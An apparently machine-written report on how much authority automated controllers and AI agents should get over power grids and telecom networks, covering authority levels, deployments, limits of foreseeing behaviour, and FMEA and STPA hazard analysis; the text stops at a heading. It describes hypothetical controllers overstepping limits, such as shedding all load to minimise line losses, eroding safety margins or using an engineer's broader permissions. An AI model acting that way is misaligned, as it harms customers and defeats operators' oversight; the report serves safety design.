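# Foreseeing and limiting what an automated system may do with control of energy and communications networks

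## Handing control of a network to an automated system

Power grids and communications networks run on automatic equipment that sends commands without waiting for a person. This equipment ranges from simple relays that disconnect damaged power lines to elaborate software that retunes mobile antennas across a region. In the last few years, grid companies and telecom firms have begun to add AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through software tools. Someone has to decide what each of these machines is allowed to do without having seen everything it will do.

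In the rest of this report, a controller is any automated system that sends commands to a network, from a simple relay to an AI agent. The designer builds or configures the controller and decides what it may command. The operator is the person or company that runs the network day to day and is responsible for it. A controller's authority is the set of commands it can carry out without someone else's approval. A handover is the moment a controller gains new authority. An unlisted failure is a harmful behaviour that no one had written down before it happened.

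If a program has recommended settings for a year and the operator then lets it apply them itself, the operator has handed over control, even though nobody changed the program's code.

### Control of a power grid

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption continuously. When consumption exceeds generation, the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Voltage also has to stay within a band at every point on the grid, which is a more local problem. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines stability as the ability to hold frequency and voltage steady through a shock such as the loss of a large generator, and warns that instability can end in widespread blackouts.

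A power grid is controlled at several speeds. A protection relay measures current and voltage at one spot and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a short circuit, usually within about a tenth of a second. Over the following seconds, governors on the generators raise or lower output as the frequency changes, regulators correct the voltage, and a central program sends adjustments to selected plants. People act over minutes, supervising dispatch, which sets how much each plant produces, and switching, which opens and closes breakers to reroute power or isolate equipment for repair.

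Grid operators prepare for equipment loss with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major element. Suppose one line carries 800 megawatts into a city. If it trips, that power shifts almost instantly onto the neighbouring lines, so they need spare capacity beforehand. Without it, the grid can suffer a cascade, in which each loss overloads or disconnects something else. Each relay may work as designed by disconnecting its own line to protect it, but together these disconnections break up the grid.

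The N-1 rule requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component. A controller that commands many breakers or batteries could cause several losses with one bad instruction, and meeting the rule does not ensure that the grid would withstand them.

### Control of a communications network

Communications networks run several kinds of control side by side and have no single quantity, like a power grid's frequency, to hold steady. Routers forward traffic, exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and find new paths when a link fails. Name lookup turns a name, such as a website's, into a machine's numerical address; when it breaks, nobody can reach the machine even if it is running perfectly. In a mobile network, base stations divide airtime among phones every few milliseconds, while slower software sets antenna angles and transmission power. Much of the network now consists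 of software on general-purpose servers, so another layer of programs starts, moves and stops that software as demand for cloud capacity changes.

Belter and Głąbowski (2026) recount in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that, for decades, human experts monitored networks through management systems and changed settings by predefined procedures. Next came closed-loop control, in which software monitors the network, analyses the readings, chooses a correction, applies it and measures the result. People still wrote the rules that the early loops followed. Two later developments let one program control more. Software-defined networking moved the choice of paths from the forwarding equipment to logically centralised software. Open RAN, an architecture with open interfaces for radio networks, added controllers that can host applications from different developers. Belter and Głąbowski worry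 chiefly about applications that are each acceptable alone but conflict on shared equipment.

Faults also spread differently in communications networks than in power grids. When a power line fails, the power it carried shifts to neighbouring lines. In a communications network, a wrong route or name record spreads because other machines accept and copy it, and distance offers little protection. Overload can still spread a failure, since a failed site's traffic moves to the remaining sites.

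### Four degrees of authority

An automated controller can have one of four levels of authority over any given command. If it only advises, it calculates and recommends an action, and a person carries it out by other means. If it acts after approval, it prepares the command and sends it once a person agrees. If it acts unless vetoed, it announces the command, waits a set time and sends it if nobody objects. If it acts alone, it sends the command immediately and people find out afterwards.

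Approval and veto rules can look alike on a screen, but when an operator doesn't respond because they are busy, asleep or overwhelmed by alarms, an approval rule stops the action and a veto rule lets it through. On the strict definition of authority, a controller that needs approval has none, provided the person actually examines what they approve.

Nobody can approve or veto the action of a relay that must respond within a tenth of a second, so relays have acted alone for about a century. Grid engineers accept this because each relay can do only one thing. A dispatch schedule that changes every few minutes leaves time for a person to review the changes. A controller's authority has little to do with its intelligence. A relay has no intelligence, yet it has more authority than a language model that can explain an entire blackout but isn't connected to a breaker.

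Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article on agents in grid operation, distinguishes assistants from autonomous agents by whether their access rights let them only read data or also write it. In a pilot at a distribution grid company, software fetches missing documents and writes what it extracts into the planning data. A control-room agent from the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB-AST works much closer to the live grid but has read-only access in its pilots, so it is effectively an assistant despite being called an agent.

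ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a specification from the European telecoms standards body, sets out a scale of network autonomy. It splits network management into five kinds of task and, at each level, assigns each kind to people, the system, or both. One kind, "intent", covers the goal, such as a coverage target for a district, and its translation into detailed instructions.

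| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2, preliminary | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3, intermediate | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4, advanced | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

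Level 2 corresponds roughly to acting after approval, since people decide and the system executes. Level 4 is close to acting alone towards a goal that people helped set. Level 3 is less clear. ETSI specifies that a human-reviewed decision prevails at every level if it conflicts with the system's own, but leaves open how people and the system collaborate on a shared task. A Level 3 system might therefore need approval before it acts, or it might act unless someone objects. Anyone judging a handover needs to know which of these applies, and it can't be determined from the level number alone.

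### Where deployment stands in late 2026

In grid control rooms, AI mostly advises. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is an example. A user asks a question in ordinary language, a language model works out which analysis it needs, and a specialised agent calls a conventional engineering program to do the calculations. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) describes two such analyses. Optimal power flow looks for the best generator settings, usually the cheapest, that keep every line and voltage within limits. N-1 contingency analysis removes elements from a model of the grid and checks whether the rest would keep working.

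Jin and Kim tested the system on IEEE test cases, which are standard model grids, and report correct solutions with every language model they tried. The smaller models were about as accurate as the larger ones and answered faster. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, an article for general readers, lists GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet among the models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken. It quotes Kim as saying that the system "doesn't replace operators; it empowers them". The experiments are good evidence that a language model can pick the right solver and report its results accurately, but weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a live control room, where measurements can be late or wrong and the user may ask the wrong question.

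The California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, already uses AI agents to analyse requests to take generators or lines out of service. Power companies send it more than 700 new requests a day. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night the agents analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies before the reviewers start work. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system with the California ISO, so his favourable account warrants some caution. It is more useful for its description of who holds authority. The reviewers make the final decisions, and he describes no agent that itself sends a switching or dispatch command.

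Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses AI agents at the planning stage, in studies of whether new plants can connect to its grid. Amazon's cloud division, which supplies the agents, says they cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions.

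Such systems are still the exception. CSIS says AI on the American grid is at the pilot stage, and cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, compared with 70% for asset management and planning. Many of those operators wanted software to only advise on critical decisions. But the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued guidance on AI in such industrial control systems.

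Research agents already act alone on simulated grids. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project despite the name, assesses whether a new connection would overload the network. Its language model plans the steps, runs simulations through eleven tools, changes generator output to relieve overloads, and tests again. Fixed rules serve only as safety guardrails. According to the paper, before any utility could use it, someone would have to settle how it connects to the software that runs real control rooms and whether regulators would accept its decisions. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that outside a simulator, an agent's errors can build up over repeated rounds of observing, reasoning and acting, and some actions cannot be undone.

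Telecom operators have given automated systems more authority. Since May 2024, TDC NET in Denmark has used software to manage the energy use of its radio cells. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET Achieve Level 4 Autonomy Certification from TM Forum* reports that this saves roughly 5% of the energy needed to send a gigabyte across the part of the network concerned. TM Forum, the industry association that certifies these levels, gave it the first Level 4 certificate. In the United States, T-Mobile's technology chief said that its autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). People could hardly have reviewed each of them. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon plans to install Ericsson's radio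 controller nationwide and has already used it for its own application, which removes manual work from moving home-internet customers between radio technologies.

TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) gives TM Forum's latest count as 53 Level 4 certifications at 20 companies, up from 15 at six a year earlier. Each certificate covers one job in one part of a network, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) shows, so the count does not mean that 20 networks run themselves. Australia's NBN Co earned its certificate for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. The system predicts the trouble, isolates the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". People still set the objective and deal with whatever falls outside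 that flow. Malaysia's DNB has Level 4 validation, with human supervision, for three of five categories of radio fault. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that, according to the company, those three make up 98% of its daily incidents. Unfamiliar failures may well fall in the remaining 2%.

Networks look less advanced when assessed as a whole. In a TM Forum survey summarised by Fierce Network, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, though the association admits that its assessment tool is too subjective. The same article cites an Accenture study that found 79% of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1. The two results are hard to reconcile for the typical company, but neither suggests that Level 4 is common across a whole network.

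Telecom is probably ahead partly because its mistakes tend to be less harmful and easier to reverse. Software can turn a badly angled antenna back within minutes, whereas closing the wrong breaker can injure a repair crew or wreck a transformer that takes months to replace. Even so, much of what telecom agents do is still advice. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, with unsupervised execution as a longer-term ambition. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) outlines a similar staged plan at Orange, in which agents first assist and recommend, then act within defined boundaries, and only after that coordinate across the network.

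Letting a system act unless a person vetoes the action is the hardest degree of control to identify in practice, because the term "human supervision" could describe this arrangement, a person who approves every step, or one who reads the log the next morning.

No automated system has full control yet in any of these cases. Telecoms Tech News cites research on 50 telecom operators, all of which still had a person reviewing exceptions. None of the grid agents described here commands live equipment. Each further handover of control will raise two questions. How much of the controller's behaviour can its designer foresee? Since the designer will not foresee all of it, how should the designer and the operator limit the controller's authority?

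## Why a designer's list of behaviours is incomplete

Before deciding how much authority to give a controller, a designer usually tries to list everything it might do. There are several separate arguments that such a list must be incomplete. Some apply even to a network that uses only relays, while others apply only to software that searches for its own solutions. One of the arguments, from the theory of computation, proves less than people often claim.

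### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, made an early argument of this kind in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. Programs of this sort scored each possible move by weighing factors such as captured pieces and mobility. From time to time the program stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. He had chosen the factors, but the program set the weights itself, and its tactics could surprise him.

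Wiener granted that people might eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but the machine could finish its task long before they did. He compared the person in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, being able to disconnect a controller at any moment is not enough if the operator cannot tell that it is going wrong.

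Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives his main argument, that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes him naming Wiener as his target. Samuel wrote that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from the programmer's rules.

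Samuel explained where a machine's behaviour comes from, but Wiener was asking whether anyone knows that behaviour beforehand. A page of axioms implies thousands of theorems that its author never thought of. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" similarly follow from the rules whether or not the programmer has worked them out. The designer's list can therefore be incomplete even if Samuel is right about the behaviour's origin. His reply does count against the idea that a controller must develop a will of its own before it becomes dangerous, and a failure missing from the list doesn't require one.

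Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for Samuel's view. But he also observed in 1981 that people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener imagined still did not fully exist. Because machines had been given so little authority, there had been few opportunities for the harm Wiener feared to occur.

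### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about systems that did not use machine learning. He argued that systems with two particular properties will produce accidents nobody anticipated, however carefully people design and run them.

Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. For example, two pumps that look independent on a diagram may share a power supply. In a linear system, by contrast, a fault affects the next step in a familiar sequence. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with no slack and little time to improvise. If a system has both properties, several small failures will sometimes combine in a way that nobody listed, and the damage will spread before anyone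 understands it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they arise from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

A network with 1,000 major elements has 1,000 possible single losses, which the N-1 rule covers. It also has 499,500 possible pairs of losses and about 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can study each one by hand, and the count excludes software faults and wrong measurements.

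A power grid is almost as tightly coupled as a system can be. Generation has to match consumption continuously, and when a line trips, its power shifts to neighbouring lines almost at once, so nobody can pause the process to decide what to do. Reserves and batteries add only a little slack.

A grid is much more complex during a disturbance than in normal operation. Normally it is fairly linear, since engineers know the equations for power flow and can calculate the effect of losing each line. During a disturbance, relays, voltage regulators and the electronics of solar plants all react to the same abnormal voltage according to their own settings, and each reaction changes the voltage that the others measure. A controller that commands many of these devices makes the grid more complex still, because equipment that used to fail independently now shares one program. Communications networks are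 inherently more complex than grids, but they are more loosely coupled in one respect, since a router can hold or resend data while a grid cannot hold back electricity.

The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied "high reliability organisations", which ran dangerous, complicated systems but had very few serious accidents. Examples included air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and some nuclear power plants. The researchers credited the organisations' working habits. Staff reported small errors and treated them as signs of larger trouble, they rehearsed constantly, and in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. If that explanation is right, people can catch an unlisted failure while it is still small.

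The reply is strongest for failures that develop slowly. Staff with these habits may well notice antenna settings that drift over several days, but they can do little about a fault that crosses a grid in seconds. Their skill also came from years of running the same system, and no one has that experience with a new controller. The research has a selection problem as well, because it covered organisations that had succeeded so far, and rare accidents can take decades to appear. Perrow's theory, by contrast, is compatible with any number of safe years, because it gives no accident rate. It supports the claim that a hazard list is incomplete, but an operator can't use it to estimate how soon the missing items will matter.

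### Systems tuned to expected trouble

A model from 1999 gives a more precise reason why careful design can leave a system exposed. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forest on a square lattice of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or holding one tree. A spark lands somewhere. If it lands on a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The forester wants a high yield Y, which is the density of trees left after the fire:

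Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of sites with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns.

If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with density only up to a point. Beyond that, most of the trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy nearly all of them. Planting by design avoids this. In one version, the forester knows where sparks usually fall and adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. This produces a dense forest, divided by firebreaks of empty sites, with a yield above 0.9. The firebreaks are concentrated where sparks are common, so the largest unbroken blocks of trees stand where the forester least expects fire.

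This forest does much better than a random one against the sparks it was planned for, but it has two weaknesses that a random forest lacks. A single misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. And if sparks begin to fall evenly instead of in the concentrated pattern the forest was planned for, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle name the electric power network as a real system that is strong and fragile in the same way, though they stress that the model does not realistically represent any specific system.

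The same thing can happen on a grid. Suppose four identical parallel lines, each able to carry 400 megawatts, supply a city. Under the N-1 rule they may carry a total of 1,200 megawatts, because if any one line fails, the other three can carry 400 each. A cautious operator who sends only 800 megawatts can withstand the loss of any two lines. A controller whose task is to cut costs is likely to send the full 1,200, because the extra power is cheap and the rule allows it. If two lines then fail together, each of the remaining two has to carry 600 megawatts, 50% over its limit, because the controller has used up the margin that protected the city against failures the rule doesn't cover.

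Carlson and Doyle point out that engineers commonly deal with this by accepting less than the best expected performance. In the example, protecting against a second loss means carrying a third less power than the lines could, and someone has to justify that reduction every day that nothing goes wrong. The controller can also be the weak point. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) compares such systems to an organism that copes well with changes in its surroundings but may easily die if a microbe damages the mechanism that regulates it.

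*Re-inventing Willis* criticises another part of the theory. In a generalised version of the model, Carlson and Doyle derive a power law for the sizes of failures, in which very large failures are rare but far from negligible. According to the critique, they have to assume other power laws at the start to get this result. That is a fair objection to the theory as an explanation of the sizes of failures, but the fragility does not depend on the power law. It follows directly from where the forester put the firebreaks.

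### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has that property. The property must concern what the program does rather than how its text is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never sends a command to open a breaker" is an example.

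Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open a breaker. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then, if P finishes, opens a breaker. The new program opens a breaker only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no such checker can exist.

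*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) lists Rice's theorem among the results that limit what designers can know about AI systems. It also quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who conclude that there are theoretical limits to verifying "a particular piece of code" without running it. Rice's theorem does not support that conclusion, because it rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, while a designer needs a proof about one program and can choose a program that makes the proof easy.

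Suppose the last step of a battery controller replaces any requested output above 50 megawatts with 50. Even if a million lines of code come before that step, an engineer can prove from the last step alone that the controller will never request more than 50 megawatts, provided no other part of the program can send commands to the battery. Engineers add more restrictions when they write software for dangerous equipment. They forbid loops without a fixed limit, set the amount of memory in advance, and keep the number of possible states small enough for a computer to check them all. Their checking tools may also return an inconclusive result, which the theorem allows, and the engineers then simplify the program until the tool can reach a conclusion.

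Most neural networks used as controllers carry out a fixed number of calculations for each output, so Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about them either. Such proofs are difficult because the number of possible inputs is enormous. An AI agent that writes and runs new programs is much closer to the arbitrary program in Rice's proof, and a designer who wants guarantees has to restrict what those programs can access.

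Restricting a system reduces its performance and leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide which properties to prove. A request for 50 megawatts can be within its limit and still overload a line if it arrives at the wrong moment, and a tool will check for that only if an engineer has thought of it.

### Predicting a more capable controller

Another difficulty is that the people judging a controller cannot predict exactly what it will do if it is better at its task than they are. This is usually called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a mind greater than his own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves.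 Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a program stronger than themselves, though they still knew that it would try to win.

Arbital compares the chess program Deep Blue with an invented program, RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means it has found something she missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. When a capable controller sends a strange command, a control-room operator can't tell from its strangeness alone whether it is a clever solution or a fault.

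Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn, but can confidently predict that they will get there. A reader commented on the essay that this is unremarkable, since the same is true of every thermostat. Nobody can predict when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, but the room will stay at 20 degrees.

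An outcome can be predictable even when the actions that produce it are not, and grids have relied on this for a century. Nobody knows in the morning which generators will adjust their output at noon, but everyone expects the frequency to stay near 50 hertz. An engineer who knows the room's temperature can predict what a thermostat will do, whereas a weaker player who sees the board cannot predict the chess program Deep Blue's next move.

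Yampolskiy gives a short proof that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. But a person can sometimes predict a decision without being able to make it. An engineer might learn what a controller will do by running a copy in a simulator, without being able to match it in real time. The proof also concerns exact prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He cites work on simple computer models whose details emerge only when someone runs them, but whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules. A grid operator mostly needs to predict large-scale behaviour, such as whether every voltage will stay within its band.

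How much the argument matters therefore depends on what the controller can do. Arbital notes that the argument may fail in a very simple, closed domain, where people may already know the best play. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that a chess program may make moves no human could predict, but it generally does nothing except play chess. A controller that can only set the output of ten batteries is similarly limited, whereas an AI agent with general software tools has an open-ended set of things it could try.

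A controller can surprise people without being more intelligent than they are overall. Yampolskiy quotes a passage on systems that are less competent than a human but search among possibilities that humans handle badly. Switching plans for a power grid are one such set of possibilities, because forty switches, each open or closed, have about a trillion combinations.

### When the objective leaves something out

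Deep Blue's programmers could be content to predict the result because winning was all they wanted from it, but people want more than one thing from a power grid. In 1960, Wiener illustrated the danger with a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also described a machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war, which might win on points even if the nation did not survive. Wiener wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

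The same mistake is easy to make on a distribution line. Suppose a utility asks a controller to reduce the energy that the line loses as heat. At a given voltage, the loss grows with roughly the square of the power delivered. If the line delivers 10 megawatts at full demand and loses 0.4, then with P as the power delivered and L as the loss, both in megawatts:

L = 0.004 P²

The utility sets a target of 0.1 megawatts for the loss. Raising the voltage by 5% would reduce the loss by about 9%, to 0.36 megawatts. Disconnecting half the demand would meet the target immediately, because the loss would fall to 0.004 × 5², or 0.1 megawatts. If the instruction is to minimise the loss, the best solution is to disconnect everyone.

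Measuring the loss as a percentage does not help, since L/P is 0.004 P, which also falls towards zero as customers disappear. The designer could instead add a penalty c for each megawatt of demand that the controller fails to serve, so that it minimises

0.004 P² + c(10 − P)

When the penalty c is below 0.08, the total is lowest at P = 125c. A penalty of 0.05, for example, still leaves 3.75 megawatts of demand without power. When c is 0.08 or more, the total is lowest when the controller serves everybody.

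That repairs one omission, but the formula still leaves out the risk of excessive voltage and the wear on switches. The controller may hold the voltage at the very top of its permitted band, where a sudden fall in demand can push it over the limit. Excessive voltage was central to the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Or the controller may operate the switches so often that they wear out.

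An optimiser will sacrifice a large amount of anything its objective omits if that brings even a tiny gain in the quantity the objective measures. A weak optimiser may never make such a trade. A controller that tries only small voltage changes will not find load shedding, and one without authority over customers' supply cannot carry it out. An unchanged objective that has been harmless for years can therefore become dangerous when the operator installs a stronger search algorithm or lets the controller issue more commands.

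A modern language model would probably understand that "reduce losses" does not mean "disconnect the customers", so Wiener's fables of literal-minded genies are less apt than they were. But the system must also act on that understanding, and in systems like GridMind the language model passes the calculation to a conventional solver, which works with whatever formula it receives. Denying the system the command to shed load is a more dependable protection. Researchers have also proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the best.

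### Which limits apply to which controllers

An operator who installed no capable optimiser would avoid Vingean uncertainty, because nothing on the network would be better than the operator's engineers at finding solutions. Incomplete objectives would also matter much less. A relay's objective is incomplete, because it protects its own line regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid, but the relay can't search for extreme ways to do so.

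The arguments of Perrow and of Carlson and Doyle would still fully apply to that operator, because they concern the network and how people have tuned it, and were true of grids before anyone connected a computer. Wiener's point about speed would also apply, since a relay has finished acting long before anyone can ask why it acted. Rice's theorem falls outside this division because it applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones. A designer can avoid the problem it raises by keeping the program simple enough to check.

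A capable optimiser also makes the older problems worse. It is good at finding unused margin, which protects a network against failures the plan doesn't cover, and it can change many devices together. But it may also run the network more cheaply and respond to some emergencies better than people could. Unless the controller is an agent with general software tools, its designer can usually list the commands it can issue, though not everything it will do with them. That list is a workable place to start looking for harm.

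## Listing the harmful actions that can be foreseen

A hazard analysis systematically lists the ways a system could cause harm. For a controller, it should start with a list of every command the controller can send. That list has to come from the controller's access rights, because the design document covers only what the designer meant the controller to do.

An imaginary AI agent manages voltage in one region of a grid. Its designer wants it to set voltage targets for power plants and to switch shunt reactors, which are large coils that lower the nearby voltage while connected. The coils do this by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the nearby voltage.

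An agent may log in with an engineer's account to read measurements. If that account can also change relay settings, so can the agent, and the list has to include that command even if nobody plans for the agent to use it. The list also has to include anything the agent could do through another program or with a password stored in a file it can open. Giving the agent its own account with fewer permissions shortens the list and is often less work than analysing the extra commands.

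Each entry should give the command's range and how often the agent can repeat it, since constant switching wears out a breaker that would last for decades in normal use. It should also record effects that the command's name does not suggest. In early 2025, for example, Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was a constant fraction of the power they produced. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate the effect. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that produces P megawatts absorbs Q megavars, the unit of reactive power, where

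Q = P × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.203 P

Cutting 500 megawatts of output removes about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption, which raises the voltage. An instruction to produce less power therefore also belongs in the inventory as a voltage command.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers traditionally turn such an inventory into a list of dangers through failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. They take each part of the system, list the ways it can fail, and trace what each failure would do. Many teams also score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A reactor breaker that sticks open might score 7 × 3 × 2, or 42. A voltage sensor that slowly drifts might score 7 × 2 × 9, or 126, because the drift is hard to notice, so the team would deal with the sensor first. The scores are judgments, and their products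 only suggest which failures to deal with first.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers worn and broken equipment thoroughly, but it starts from something failing. If the agent disconnects a working reactor through a working breaker to correct a dip in voltage, the voltage may jump even though no part has failed. A careful team could add "agent sends the wrong command" as a failure of the agent, but FMEA does little to help them work out which commands would be wrong, and when.

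### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it.

The analyst first lists the losses people want to avoid. For the voltage agent, these might be a blackout, damaged equipment or an injured worker. The analyst then lists the hazards, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes as system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard here is a voltage so high that plants are close to disconnecting, though it may cause no loss under milder conditions. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the voltage must stay well below the level at which plants disconnect.

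The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends each command and which measurements come back. The agent sends targets to power plants and commands to open or close the reactor breakers, and it receives voltages and breaker positions. Control-room staff set the agent's goal and can overrule it. The diagram also has to include the relays at the plants, which the agent can't command, because they disconnect a plant when the voltage exceeds a set limit.

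Once the diagram is finished, the analyst asks what would happen if each command were missing, wrongly given, mistimed or held too long. Any of these cases that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action.

| Command | Missing | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a plant's voltage target | Voltage keeps rising until plants disconnect | Voltage is already low and falls below its band | Arrives as voltage is falling and deepens the fall | Target is still low when evening demand pulls voltage down |
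| Connect a reactor | Voltage keeps rising until plants disconnect | Low voltage falls further | Arrives after the first plants have disconnected | Reactor still absorbs when the region needs support |
| Disconnect a reactor | Low voltage persists | High voltage rises further | Comes just before a sudden rise | Reactor is still out when voltage rises again |

Disconnecting a reactor helps when the voltage is low but is dangerous when it is high, so the analyst cannot give the command a fixed rating and has to record the conditions that make it unsafe.

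The final step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the agent might leave a reactor out after the voltage has recovered because its measurements are a minute old, or because the designer capped the number of switchings to protect the breakers. The agent might read the voltage on one side of a transformer while the relay that disconnects a plant reads it on the other side. Or it might send the right command to a stuck breaker, which FMEA would also have found. The table alone isn't enough because each of these causes needs a different remedy.

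STPA depends heavily on the diagram. If the analyst leaves a controller out, none of its commands appear in the table. It also gives no probabilities. For a grid controller, it makes sense to use FMEA for the equipment and STPA for the commands.

Analysts have only recently begun using STPA on AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that it could identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of AI companies' existing tests and emergency procedures. Because he compared STPA with unstructured methods, his result doesn't show whether it finds more than a well-run FMEA. Counting hazards wouldn't show that either, since one analyst may list as five entries what another lists as one.

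*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to the danger of people losing control of an AI system. One resulting constraint is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A grid operator could break that constraint by replacing the agent's language model with a stronger one while leaving the safeguards unchanged.

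### Why enumeration runs out

Even a complete list of single failures and single commands would leave out the combinations Perrow warned about. A grid with 10,000 major elements has about 50 million possible pairs of losses and 167 billion sets of three. At one millisecond each, a computer would need 14 hours to check the pairs and more than five years to check the sets of three. A thousand computers could finish the sets of three in two days but would need 13 years for the sets of four. The results would be useless by then because the flows on a grid change every few minutes.

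A millisecond is also optimistic. In one set of tests, Albustami and Taha needed roughly 15 seconds per event to simulate in detail how relays and controls would respond on a 2,000-node model grid. At that speed, simulating the 50 million pairs would take nearly 24 years.

Engineers can reduce the number of combinations they check by concentrating on lines that share a tower or a substation and ignoring pairs at opposite ends of the country. This makes the work manageable, but they have to assume in advance which combinations matter. Even a long list of lost elements leaves out changes in plant output, wrong relay settings and badly timed switching. In Spain in 2025, for example, the voltage was already climbing fast almost a minute before the first large disconnection.

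### The blackout of 28 April 2025

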